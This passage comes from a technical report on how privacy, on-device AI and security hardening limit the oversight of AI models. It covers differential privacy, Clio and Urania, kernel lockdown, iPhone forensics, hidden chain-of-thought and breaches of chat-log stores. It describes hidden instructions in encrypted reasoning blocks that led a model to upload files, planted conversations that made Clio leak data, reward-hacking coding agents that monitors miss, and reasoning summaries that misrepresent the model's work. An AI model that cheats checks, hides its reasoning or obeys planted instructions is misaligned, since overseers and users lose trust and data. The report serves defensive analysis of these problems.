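The provider also can't withdraw a faulty version immediately. It can replace the model for everyone on its own servers, but each phone has to download the replacement, and some phones are switched off or short of storage. If 10% of the phones that still have the faulty version replace it each day, 0.9⁷ or 48% still have it after a week. After 30 days, 4% still have it, which is about 42,000 phones out of a million.

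### What Android and Apple devices report

On Android phones, a system service called AICore runs Google's small model, Gemini Nano. According to Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation, AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers and has no direct internet access. Zhang and Couque (2024) explain in *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* that filters on the phone check both the prompt and the answer. Neither document mentions an alert to Google when a filter blocks something. AICore's downloads go through a separate open-source app. 9to5Google reports that this app can also carry combined statistics from many phones without sending any phone's raw data.

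Google's *About Android AICore* says a phone keeps the old model for up to three days after an update, so it can switch back immediately if the new one runs into an error. But a filter that misses a new jailbreak causes no error, so the phone would probably classify the update as stable and delete the old version.

Apple's privacy statement of September 2026 says that when a device passes a request to Private Cloud Compute, the company may collect the approximate size of the request and response, the feature used and the time taken, without linking them to an account. Users who opt in also contribute to statistics about trends, including trends in content. A user can switch on a log of requests and export it, but it covers only requests that left the device. A bank investigating an employee's iPhone could not use this log to find out what the phone's own model did.

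### What local software leaves behind

Processing prompts locally doesn't stop software from recording them. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested LM Studio and Ollama, two popular programs for running models on a personal computer, and llama.cpp, an engine such programs use to run the model. They put a unique random code in each prompt, then searched the computer's memory and disk for it.

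A single request to llama.cpp left 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt in memory. After twelve users took turns on the same server process, the researchers could recover prompts from 11 of them. A patch that erased some of the leftover data cut the amount of recovered text by 69%, but prompts from 11 users remained because the software copies a prompt at many stages and the patch missed some of the copies. Shutting down the server removed the prompts from the memory that the researchers could examine.

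By default, LM Studio saved prompts in a plain-text log on disk, where the researchers found them days later. Turning off one setting stopped the logging. The researchers found no prompts in Ollama's files, and neither program sent any over the network during the tests.

Sharing one llama.cpp server among several people creates further leaks. If the owner has switched on saved conversations, a user with a valid key could load another user's conversation. This worked in all 200 attempts, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other user's secret. The server also responds faster when somebody has already sent the same opening text, so a user could test guesses about what others had written. With one model, the first word arrived after about 0.3 seconds instead of 3. On 4 July 2026 Ibrahim and colleagues counted 32,723 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach.

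Suppose one of the bank's programmers runs a model in LM Studio, which keeps a plain-text log of prompts. The bank's investigators would want that log after an incident, but an intruder on the laptop would copy it too. The programmer may not know the log exists, and the investigators can't count on having it, since anyone who wants to hide their prompts can turn logging off.

### Randomised response

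A provider can learn something from its users' devices even if each one sends a deliberately unreliable answer. In randomised response, the provider sends every device a yes-or-no question, such as whether its filter blocked a request for malware this week. Each device sends back the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. Popular Science's *Here’s how Apple can figure out which emojis are popular* explains that this gives each person plausible deniability, while the organisers can work out the average because they know how they added the noise.

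A parameter ε sets the strength of the protection. It comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what an observer sees. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the usual definition, in which adding or removing a record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. In randomised response each device protects its own answer, so a "yes" may be at most e^ε times likelier from a device where the event happened than from one where it didn't. Setting p/(1 − p) = e^ε gives

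p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

With ε = 1, a device answers truthfully about 73% of the time. If the event happened on a share π of the devices, the expected share of "yes" answers is

q = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π).

The provider observes q and solves for π:

π = (q − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

With n devices, the standard error of this estimate, which is its typical distance from the truth, is

√(q(1 − q)/n) / (2p − 1).

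Suppose a million devices respond and the event never happened on any of them. About 269,000 will still answer "yes", and chance will typically move that number by about 440 in either direction. Dividing 440 by 2p − 1, which is 0.46, gives a standard error of about 960 devices, or 0.1 percentage points. If an update makes the model crash on 2% of phones, the provider will see it easily, since 20,000 phones is about 20 times the standard error.

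Misuse on ten devices (0.001% of them) adds fewer than five "yes" answers to the 269,000. No analysis of the total can detect so small an increase. The provider would need answers from about 83 billion devices for a misuse rate of ten in a million to be three standard errors above zero. Inspecting the phones that answered "yes" wouldn't be practical either, because about seven of the ten misused phones would be mixed in with 269,000 others.

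Apple uses a variant of this method to find popular prompts for Genmoji, its custom emoji. It polls devices at random for a particular fragment of text, and sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it. Apple presents this as a guarantee that it will never see rare prompts, but it also means that Apple would never see a dangerous prompt that only ten people used.

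Companies sometimes choose weaker protection. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* gives ε = 4 for one statistic about its Safari browser. At that setting, a device in the yes-or-no scheme would send its true answer 98% of the time, and the standard error would fall to about 140 devices, which is still far too large to detect ten devices. Asking the same devices again and averaging the answers would also reduce the error, but the privacy losses add up, so ten questions at ε = 1 can cause as much privacy loss as one at ε = 10.

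Attackers can also send false answers. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* notes that malicious reports are hard to detect when nobody can see any single report. Apple therefore checks cryptographically that each hidden report is valid. This stops one device from submitting a million votes, but a false answer can still pass the check, and someone misusing a model has every reason to make their device answer "no".

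### Adding the noise after counting

The result is much more accurate if a trusted machine counts the true answers first and adds noise only to the total. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google does this with trusted execution environments (TEEs). The phone encrypts its data and attaches a list of the programs that may process it. A key service, which also runs in a TEE, releases the decryption key only to those programs. A small model then sorts each text into a category, and another program counts the texts in each category, adds noise to the totals and releases them. Google has used the system to learn which topics people record in its Recorder app.

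The table compares the methods for a yes-or-no question put to a million devices. The last row is based on the simplest way of adding noise to a count.

| Where the noise goes in | ε | Standard error | Could the provider see 10 devices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each device's answer | 1 | About 960 devices | No |
| Each device's answer | 4 | About 140 devices | No |
| The final total | 1 | About 1.4 devices | Yes, if it asked the right question |

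Randomised response therefore misses rare misuse partly because of where it adds the noise. But even with the precise total in the last row, an investigator can't tell which ten devices to look at, and the provider has to think of the category beforehand. The text also leaves the phone in encrypted form, so the phone's owner now depends on the sealed hardware. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet protect against leaks through the size of encrypted data, program timing or memory access patterns.

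### Summaries of conversations

To discover uses that nobody thought to ask about, a program has to read the conversations. In Clio, a system that Anthropic runs on conversations it stores, AI models do the reading. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. A program converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones into clusters.
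3. It discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test measured how well Clio sorts ordinary topics, not how often it detects attackers.

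Anthropic has used Clio to catch some attackers, though. In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic banned them. But for safety work like this, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to accounts. So this success is not evidence that the private version would have been enough, because there an investigator can't recover the original text, the accounts or any small cluster.

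Tamkin and colleagues say that even with the safeguards off, Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. It also can't analyse conversations that Anthropic never stored, and the safety runs exclude trusted organisations with zero retention agreements.

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions and on several layers of checks, and has no mathematical guarantee. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that planted conversations could make a local copy of Clio reveal the medical history in up to 65% of the invented chats the attack targeted.

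Urania, from Google Research, summarizes conversations with a differential privacy guarantee. It adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and again when it measures cluster sizes, and it skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and the model that writes the summary receives only the most frequent keywords, never the conversations. An investigator therefore can't trace a summary back to a conversation, and a new kind of attack may not match any keyword on the list.

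Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public set of chatbot conversations. With no privacy noise, Urania covered 91% of the topics the Clio copy found. Coverage was 72% at the weakest privacy setting they tried and 8% at the strongest, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. They couldn't determine which topics disappeared, but small ones seem most likely. In head-to-head comparisons, an AI judge preferred Urania's summaries between 62% and 70% of the time, even at the strongest setting. A reader could therefore find the summaries good and not realise that most of the topics were missing.

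The privacy guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The separate privacy budgets add up to an ε of about 17 at the weakest setting and 5 at the strongest. With ε = 17, one conversation could in principle make a result 24 million times as likely. The guarantee also applies per conversation, so it is weaker still for a person who has many. Google nevertheless went on to use Urania on real prompts for making and editing images, in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026).

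A private summary can also be false. Takahashi and Hiraoka (2026), in *PrivCert*, deal with this by testing each statement before releasing it. They begin with a list of candidate statements written without looking at the conversations. For each one, a program finds the share of conversations that support it, adds noise and subtracts a safety margin:

L = share + noise − margin.

PrivCert releases the statement only if L reaches a threshold. On WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the threshold was 5% of conversations. With ε = 10, 1.4% of the statements PrivCert released had support from less than 5% of conversations, compared with 62% to 73% for earlier methods of generating private text.

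The tradeoff is that PrivCert withholds some statements that have enough support. It released 5.1% of the candidates at ε = 1 and 27.4% at ε = 20, while the paper's bounds imply that about 30% had enough support. At ε = 1, nearly three in ten of the few statements it released were unsupported, because the method limits how often each unsupported statement is released, not the share of such statements in the final report.

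An investigator can't recover a statement that nobody proposed, or misuse that falls below the threshold. The operator could lower the threshold for a rare danger, with little drawback if it asks only one question. With ε = 1 and a 5% limit on the chance of releasing an unsupported statement, a true statement needs only about three conversations more than the threshold to have an even chance of release. But if 200 statements share the same privacy budget, each needs about 460 more than the threshold. An operator can therefore learn a lot from a private count if it knows exactly which danger to look for, but much less if it has to look for many at once.

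Takahashi and Hiraoka also warn of an "observability blackout" when such a system runs inside sealed hardware, because the reader then has nothing to check the finished report against.

### Scanning on the device

The provider could find the ten devices by having each device scan its own prompts and report any serious match. Supporters point out that harmless prompts would stay private, since only a match would leave the device. The scanner would also read text before any encryption and could react to a single dangerous request, which none of the aggregate methods can do.

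According to Google, Android's AICore already includes scam detection that runs on the phone. A check like this can protect the user without opening a new channel to the provider, but the provider learns nothing from it.

Security researchers object mainly to the reporting. A scanner that reports matches is a surveillance channel on every device, and whoever controls its search list decides what it reports. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check iPhone photos against known images of child sexual abuse before they were uploaded to its cloud. Critics warned that governments could demand additions to the list, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. Similarly, an attacker who took over the update system for a prompt scanner could make it search for passwords or the names of a bank's customers and report them from devices that previously sent nothing.

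False alarms are another problem. Suppose the scanner wrongly flags one harmless device in a thousand. Among a million devices, it would report about 1,000 innocent people along with the ten it was meant to find, so about 99% of the alerts would be false. Someone would have to read private text to tell which alerts were real. Those ten people also have the strongest reason to disable the scanner, or to run a model without one on a laptop.

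The case for scanning is stronger on laptops the bank owns. The bank can tell its programmers what it scans for, send alerts to its own security staff, and block unapproved model software. An intruder could still misuse the scanner, but would reach only the bank's machines rather than every phone that runs the same model.

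## Locks against tampering and copying that also shut out defenders

A scanner on the bank's laptops has to monitor other programs. It gets most of its information about them from the kernel, the core program of the operating system, which starts every process and handles every file and network connection. An intruder who can alter the kernel can hide from the scanner, so operating systems can lock the kernel against everyone, including the machine's administrator, but some of these locks also stop the scanner.

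### The Linux kernel's lockdown modes

On an ordinary Linux machine, the administrator account, root, can change the kernel while it runs. Intruders with root access can load a module, which is code that becomes part of the kernel, and use it to hide their processes from every process list. Kernel lockdown, added in Linux 5.4, prevents root from changing the running kernel. According to the Linux manual page *kernel_lockdown(7)*, it turns on automatically on machines that start with Secure Boot, in which the firmware runs only signed software.

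Lockdown has two modes. Integrity mode stops programs from modifying the kernel. Confidentiality mode also stops them from reading secrets in kernel memory, such as private keys. Datadog's *Linux Hardening* lists what each mode restricts, including several tools that security monitors use.

| Tool | What a monitor can do with it | Integrity mode | Confidentiality mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel modules | Run inside the kernel | Signed modules only | Signed modules only |
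| debugfs | Read the kernel's internal debugging files | Blocked | Blocked |
| eBPF | Run small programs in the kernel that filter and report events | Can't write to other programs' memory | Can't read kernel memory either |
| kprobes | Record each time the kernel runs a chosen function | Works | Blocked |
| tracefs | Read the kernel's built-in event traces | Works | Blocked |
| perf | Sample what the processor is doing, partly from performance counters | Works | Restricted |

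Integrity mode mostly helps the defender, because it stops an intruder with root access from changing the kernel to hide activity from the monitor. Confidentiality mode makes monitoring harder. Many monitors use eBPF to copy details such as a process's parent or a file's path out of kernel memory, and the kernel can't allow this while blocking an intruder who uses eBPF to look for keys there.

Nobody can relax the lock while the machine is running. The source code, which David Howells wrote at Red Hat, puts the restrictions in a single list, with the integrity ones first. The kernel blocks every operation listed up to the current level and refuses any attempt to lower that level. If the bank suspects an intruder on a server in confidentiality mode, it has to restart the server to get its tracing tools back, but restarting erases the memory that the investigators wanted to examine.

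For this reason, Datadog recommends integrity mode in production, although it acknowledges that confidentiality mode is more secure. Datadog sells monitoring software, so it can be expected to prefer the mode that lets its products work, but its point about restarting is sound. OpenResty, another vendor, goes further in *Disabling kernel lockdown on Bottlerocket systems*, telling customers to switch lockdown off entirely on Bottlerocket, Amazon's version of Linux for running containers. This allows full tracing, but it also allows an intruder with root access to alter the kernel.

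Lockdown does give the defender one new record. When the kernel blocks an action under lockdown, it logs the name of the process and the feature the process tried to use. If the bank sends these log messages to another machine, it may notice an intruder trying to load an unsigned module.

### An official interface in place of kernel access

Apple took a different approach on the Mac, where security companies used to install their own extensions in the kernel. In 2019 it introduced Endpoint Security, an interface through which the kernel reports events, such as a program starting or a file opening, to an approved security product outside the kernel. For some events, the kernel waits for the product to allow or refuse the action. Apple has also made kernel extensions harder to install. On Macs with Apple's own processors, the owner has to lower a security setting first.

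The main benefit of moving security products out of the kernel is that a faulty one can crash without taking the whole machine down. In July 2024, a bad update to CrowdStrike's security software, part of which ran in the Windows kernel, crashed about 8.5 million computers. The move also means that an attacker who finds a flaw in one of these products doesn't immediately control everything else on the machine.

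In return, security companies can no longer decide what to record. If an attacker's technique doesn't trigger any of the events Apple has defined, the companies have to persuade Apple to add one. They also can't look inside the kernel to check that the reports are complete. The bank probably gains overall as long as the list of events is long and Apple keeps it up to date.

The iPhone has no such interface. In *With iOS 26.2 Release, Apple Reverses Course on Shutdown.log*, Frielingsdorf (2026) argues that this makes little sense because the two operating systems grow more alike with every release. Frielingsdorf works for iVerify, which sells spyware detection for iPhones, but an official interface would also make it easier for other companies to compete with it.

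### How Kaspersky investigated its own iPhones

An iPhone blocks each app from accessing other apps' data, which stops a malicious app from reading the owner's messages. The same restriction stops a security app from looking for spyware elsewhere on the phone.

In early 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed odd traffic from employees' iPhones on its office Wi-Fi. A phone would contact Apple's iMessage servers and download what might have been an attachment. It would then exchange data with an unfamiliar server for less than a minute and open a longer session with another. The connections were encrypted, so the investigators could see server names, times and volumes but no contents. They had the phones, but the available forensic software relied on old security flaws that no longer worked on modern processors. Kaspersky (2023) wrote in its first report that it was "impossible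 to inspect modern iOS devices from the inside".

The investigators turned to backups, which contain a partial copy of a phone's files. They found no malware there either, but comparing the times in the backups with the times of the suspicious connections revealed that BackupAgent, a program Apple had retired years before, had been using the network. On one phone, the service that transfers iMessage attachments recorded traffic at 10:04:11, an attachments folder changed at 10:04:54, and BackupAgent recorded traffic at 10:05:14. The investigators concluded that an attachment had arrived, infected the phone and then been deleted. They needed the network traffic to know when to look and the backups to identify the program responsible.

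To get a copy of the malware, Kaspersky set up an interception proxy, installed its certificate on phones that had been infected before, and waited for another attack. The proxy decrypted the malware's connections, but their contents had a second layer of encryption. The investigators then altered the malware as it passed through the proxy to make it use keys they knew.

The original attachment was harder to get, because the phone rejected the proxy's certificate for iMessage and the malware deleted the attachment after use. The proxy could still intercept the encrypted file, which came from a different Apple service. The investigators changed a few bytes of this file on its way to the phone, so the download failed and the malware never ran. The decryption key therefore stayed on the phone, and the investigators recovered it from a backup.

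Kaspersky named the attackers' campaign Operation Triangulation. The investigation took several months and uncovered four flaws, which the company reported to Apple. Few banks have people who could do such an investigation. The oldest traces dated from 2019, so the attackers had been active for about four years before Kaspersky noticed them. An interface that reported every program launch might have revealed BackupAgent much earlier.

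The iPhone's locks also hindered the attackers. The malware disappeared whenever the phone restarted, so the attackers had to infect the phone again. Kaspersky thinks the malware most likely disappeared because of the limits iOS imposes.

### An update that erased evidence

Investigators who can't directly inspect an iPhone depend on files that Apple created for other purposes. One is shutdown.log, which records processes that delay shutdown. In 2021 researchers found that Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, left traces in it. By 2022 Pegasus was wiping the log, so investigators began to treat an empty log as a warning sign.

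Frielingsdorf (2025), in *Key IOCs for Pegasus and Predator Spyware Cleaned With iOS 26 Update*, reported that iOS 26 overwrote this log at every restart instead of adding to it. Anyone who updated and restarted a phone erased any older traces in the log of Pegasus or of Predator, another spyware product. Missing entries must also have become a weaker warning sign, since healthy phones now lost their old entries too. Frielingsdorf advised users to save a copy of their diagnostic files before updating, and to consider waiting until Apple fixed the problem. Waiting preserved the evidence but delayed the update's security fixes.

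Apple restored the old behaviour in iOS 26.2. It is still not publicly known whether the change was deliberate or a bug, and Frielingsdorf left both possibilities open in February 2026. The damage was limited because newer versions of the spyware no longer leave these traces, but old entries already lost from phones could not be recovered.

### Hiding a model's reasoning from copiers

AI providers also lock their products against copying. One form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

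A copier especially wants the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, because this shows how to solve a problem as well as the answer. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on the outputs of GPT-5.4 mini. Trained on answers alone, the small model scored 68.4% on a mathematics test. Adding reasoning reconstructed from the answers and OpenAI's summaries raised the score to 76.0%, so even a summary helps a copier.

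Panfilov and colleagues also gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a short piece of Claude's hidden reasoning to continue, and the model's style shifted towards Claude's. They treat this as exploratory. A model could pick up the same habits from the many published Claude conversations.

When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, its reasons for hiding the model's reasoning from customers included competitive advantage, user experience and its own wish to monitor what the model was thinking. OpenAI wanted the model to reason freely, because training it to keep its reasoning polite or compliant might teach it to hide bad intentions. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things that a provider doesn't want customers to read, so hiding it from them makes it easier for the provider to leave it uncensored for its own monitors.

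Today's interfaces differ in detail:

- Anthropic states that the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought". It returns a summary, or no text at all, along with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning.
- OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning either. Customers can ask for a summary and for an encrypted copy.
- Google shows the model's thinking in its web console but gives customers' programs only a signed block, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). (That paper also describes Anthropic as returning raw reasoning on request, which Anthropic's documentation contradicts.)

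AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* explains that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, whereas Claude 4 models return a summary. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna reports searching Claude Code's session logs for the reasoning and finding a 600-character signature but no text. McCanna adds that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full thinking.

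The provider can still read everything the model writes, at least while it processes the request. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* lists monitoring this reasoning as one of the company's layers of defence. The bank, as deployer, sees only what the copier sees, because both are paying customers. In the two-view model, O(X) = f(A(X)), so anything the interface hides from the copier is also hidden from the bank. An enterprise agreement can let the bank see more than the copier, because the provider identifies the customer before showing more.

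### Encrypted blocks that the bank has to carry

The encrypted copy exists because the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. The provider could store this copy but instead sends it to the bank, whose software returns it with the next request. The bank's session logs therefore accumulate records that only the provider can read. If the bank later wants to know why an agent deleted a file, it may have the explanation on its own disk but need the provider's help to read it.

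These blocks can also contain the bank's secrets. Panfilov and colleagues found in July 2026 that a weakness in how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google handled encrypted reasoning let outsiders recover the text. They decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 agent sessions that people had published online, and found sensitive information in 4.9% of the sessions. They recovered 62 access keys and 33 passwords from the sessions of real users, as opposed to benchmark runs.

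The researchers recovered 704 private items from hidden reasoning in real users' sessions, and 64 of them appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. One common cause was that users, probably trying to be careful, asked the model to clean up a session before publishing it. The model listed the secrets it had to remove, and the list stayed in the hidden reasoning. Users couldn't read the reasoning block to remove individual secrets, so the only safe option was to delete the whole block.

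The researchers also showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a block. In one test, a model given such a block wrote a script that edited a presentation as requested but also uploaded it to the attacker's server. A monitor that checked only the visible conversation could not have found the hidden instructions, but it could have detected the upload in the script. The providers acknowledged the researchers' report, and the attacks stopped working before its publication in August.

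Anthropic now rejects requests from some accounts if anyone has changed the messages before an encrypted block. Panfilov and colleagues had proposed a similar way of tying blocks to their conversation. But the check can interfere with the bank's own precautions. If the bank removes a password from an earlier message during a session, the next request fails unless the bank also drops the affected blocks. If it drops them, the model continues without that part of its reasoning.

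### Restricting token probabilities

A model chooses each token of its answer from a list of probabilities. Suppose the bank asks a model whether to approve a payment or refer it to an employee, and the model assigns "approve" 70% and "refer" 30%. If the interface returns these probabilities, a copier learns both numbers from one request. Otherwise the copier sees only one word at a time. After n requests, the estimate of the 30% has a standard error of

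√(0.3 × 0.7 / n),

so getting this down to one percentage point takes about 2,100 requests.

Token probabilities can also reveal part of the model. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used them to extract the last layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. A provider can return probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, or for none.

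With the missing probabilities, the bank could send every payment on which the model is split 70–30 to an employee and let clearer cases through. It could also run the same 20 test prompts every morning and compare the probabilities to detect whether the provider or a reseller had quietly changed the model. Without access to them, measuring one probability for each of the 20 prompts to within a percentage point would take 42,000 requests in total. That is expensive but possible, whereas a copier would need thousands of requests for every token of training text. Restricting probabilities therefore hurts the copier more than the bank, but the same can't be said of hiding the reasoning.

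### Whether a summary is enough

A provider could answer that the bank doesn't need the full reasoning if it has a good summary. The available experiments test this only indirectly.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. In almost all of them, a monitor that read the full reasoning did substantially better than one that read only the model's actions and final answers. The researchers also asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". The monitor benefited more from reading a model's reasoning about the question than from reading only its reply. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly describes a model that admits in its reasoning that it relied on a cue, then conceals this in its answer. Text written for the user can therefore leave out what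 a monitor needs. Summaries are different, though, because they are meant to describe the reasoning.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected 2,352 legitimate coding-agent runs and 3,632 in which the agent cheated, passing a task's automatic check without doing the work as intended. An AI judge scored how suspicious each run looked. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports the share of cheating runs the judge caught when it wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate ones.

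| What the judge could read | Cheating runs caught |
|---|---|
| Actions, reasoning and references to the researchers' instructions to cheat | 82% |
| Actions and reasoning, without those references | 62% |
| Actions only | 44% |

The fair comparison is between the 62% detection rate with the agent's reasoning and the 44% rate without it, because a real attacker's agent won't usually mention that a researcher told it to cheat. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 agent sessions a day and ten of them involve cheating. A monitor that reads the reasoning would catch about six of the ten, and one that doesn't would catch about four. Either would also raise about 50 false alarms.

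These results may also support the use of summaries. Bercovich and colleagues used commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which all hide raw reasoning from ordinary customers, so the judge probably read a summary or the agent's own running commentary. If so, the text that deployers can already get is useful, and the full reasoning might raise the catch rate further. None of these experiments tested the same monitor with both the full reasoning and the provider's summary, so the size of any further gain is unknown.

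A summary can also be wrong. Panfilov and colleagues compared Claude's summary of its work on a competition problem with the reasoning they had decoded. The summary described Claude working through the geometry step by step, but in the decoded text Claude first recognised the problem and stated the answer, and only then tried to derive it. The researchers report many such mismatches, though they didn't measure how common they are. If the bank's agent had memorised the answers to a software test, a summary like this would make the cheating look like honest work.

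The provider's own monitor can read the full reasoning, but it has less information about the bank. It may detect that an agent plans to copy a folder of customer records to another server, but be unable to tell whether the bank approved the move. The bank can also leave the monitor less reasoning to read, because OpenAI lets customers choose how much a model reasons, and some models can skip reasoning altogether. Reducing reasoning saves money, but OpenAI found in its evaluations that models are easier to monitor when they reason for longer.

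A bank that insists on reading all of a model's reasoning can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no provider can withhold it. The bank would have to accept a somewhat less capable model and do all the monitoring itself. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers could eventually stop encrypting the reasoning of their older models, which copiers have less reason to imitate, so that many more people could check it.

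## Monitoring systems as targets for attackers

Intruders have repeatedly broken in through monitoring systems or stolen the data those systems had collected. Operators are therefore wary of restoring the visibility they lost to hardening by keeping every prompt, leaving a debugger in the server or showing the bank the model's full reasoning.

The basic problem is substitution. A monitoring channel can't check anyone's intentions. It checks something that stands for the operator, such as a password, a staff account or a supplier's key, and opens for anyone who has it. In the two-view model, the operator can see more than the attacker by holding some extra secret. An attacker who gets hold of that secret adds the operator's view to their own:

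A′(X) = (A(X), O(X)).

From then on, every record the operator collects is also a record for the attacker.

Attackers can gain the operator's access without stealing the secret, for example by bribing staff. In 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy the details of nearly 70,000 customers. Attackers can also break into a supplier that already has access. Separately, a court can order the operator to hand over the records.

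### Whether good access control is enough

A security engineer might reply that these are failures of access control, so the bank should secure its records properly and keep them. Much of the evidence fits this reply, since several of the largest leaks of AI chats came from databases with no working access controls. Those leaks are weak evidence about the risk to a well-run database.

But access control only narrows the group of people who can read the records. Suppose 20 people and suppliers can open the bank's prompt log, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing a credential or taking a bribe. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18% a year. Cutting the list to five reduces this to about 5%, but the bank may need the other 15 during an incident.

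Attackers with valid credentials can also avoid triggering alerts. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker got into a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. The attacker used Fireworks AI's credentials to read driver's licence data without triggering Uber's alerts.

| Who reads the records | Why the access check passes | What can still limit the loss |
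|---|---|---|
| A thief with a copied key | The key is genuine | Accepting the key only from the expected network |
| A bribed employee | The employee has permission | Requiring a second person's approval for each record |
| An intruder at a supplier | The bank gave the supplier access | Sending the supplier less data, with secrets removed |
| A party with a court order | The operator has to open the store | Not having the record in the first place |

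The reply is strongest against the thief and weakest against the court.

### Stored chats and agent traces

In January 2025 researchers at the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could query without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs from the running service, including chat histories and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it.

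Bondu, which makes an AI toy, had a web portal where parents could check their children's conversations and staff could monitor the toys. According to OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026), anyone with a Gmail account could read more than 50,000 chat logs through the portal. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that an open storage bucket at 302.ai exposed 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 chat logs, although nobody confirmed that a malicious outsider had read the files.

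The largest of these exposures involved ordinary product data rather than oversight logs. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the database settings of an app called Chat & Ask AI let almost anyone register as an "authenticated" user. A researcher had access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. An AI provider that keeps all its traffic for safety reviews could easily hold that many messages.

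Attackers turned to suppliers in October 2026. Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, counted at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents that month, and added three more by 3 November. The breach at Warp, one of these platforms, exposed agent logs and user telemetry. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that in the second of Fireworks' two incidents, attackers broke into a cloud company that hosted its development machines and reached those machines the next day. A bank that vets its direct suppliers may know nothing about the companies those suppliers rely on.

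The case closest to the bank's is that of Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the company had given Fireworks a key to a store of coding-agent traces, mostly from 2025. An attacker got the key from Fireworks and copied the traces. A few contained unredacted credentials, which the attacker used to get into some of Cursor's internal tools. The attacker found another credential there and used it to put a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace on 29 October. It stayed up for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

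Cursor kept the traces for training and offline analysis rather than oversight, but an audit log of the bank's agent sessions would contain much the same material. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials exposed in the traces, so the attacker needed very few credentials to gain further access. Cursor's monitoring detected the unauthorised activity, which is a fair reason to keep some telemetry.

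Notion, a workspace company, sent chat transcripts to Fireworks for a feature that shows customers how they use AI. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) reports that Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain any data, but Notion learned during its investigation that it had retained some. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that under 1% of workspaces were affected and that most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or where. The missing labels probably reduced the harm, but Notion still told affected customers to replace any passwords they had pasted into a chat.

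Fireworks' zero-retention setting may have surprised other customers too. It is off by default, and EconoTimes' *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (2026) reports that switching it on doesn't erase batch files a customer uploaded earlier. It isn't clear whether this had anything to do with Notion's data.

### How much a shorter retention period helps

A store that receives r records a day and keeps each one for T days holds rT records, and a thief who copies it once gets up to that many. Suppose the bank's programmers send 50,000 prompts a day. A thief could take 1.5 million prompts with the 30-day retention that Anthropic introduced for Fable 5, but 150,000 with three-day retention.

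That assumes the thief leaves straight away. An intruder who stays for D days also gets the prompts that arrive in the meantime, for a total of up to

r(T + D).

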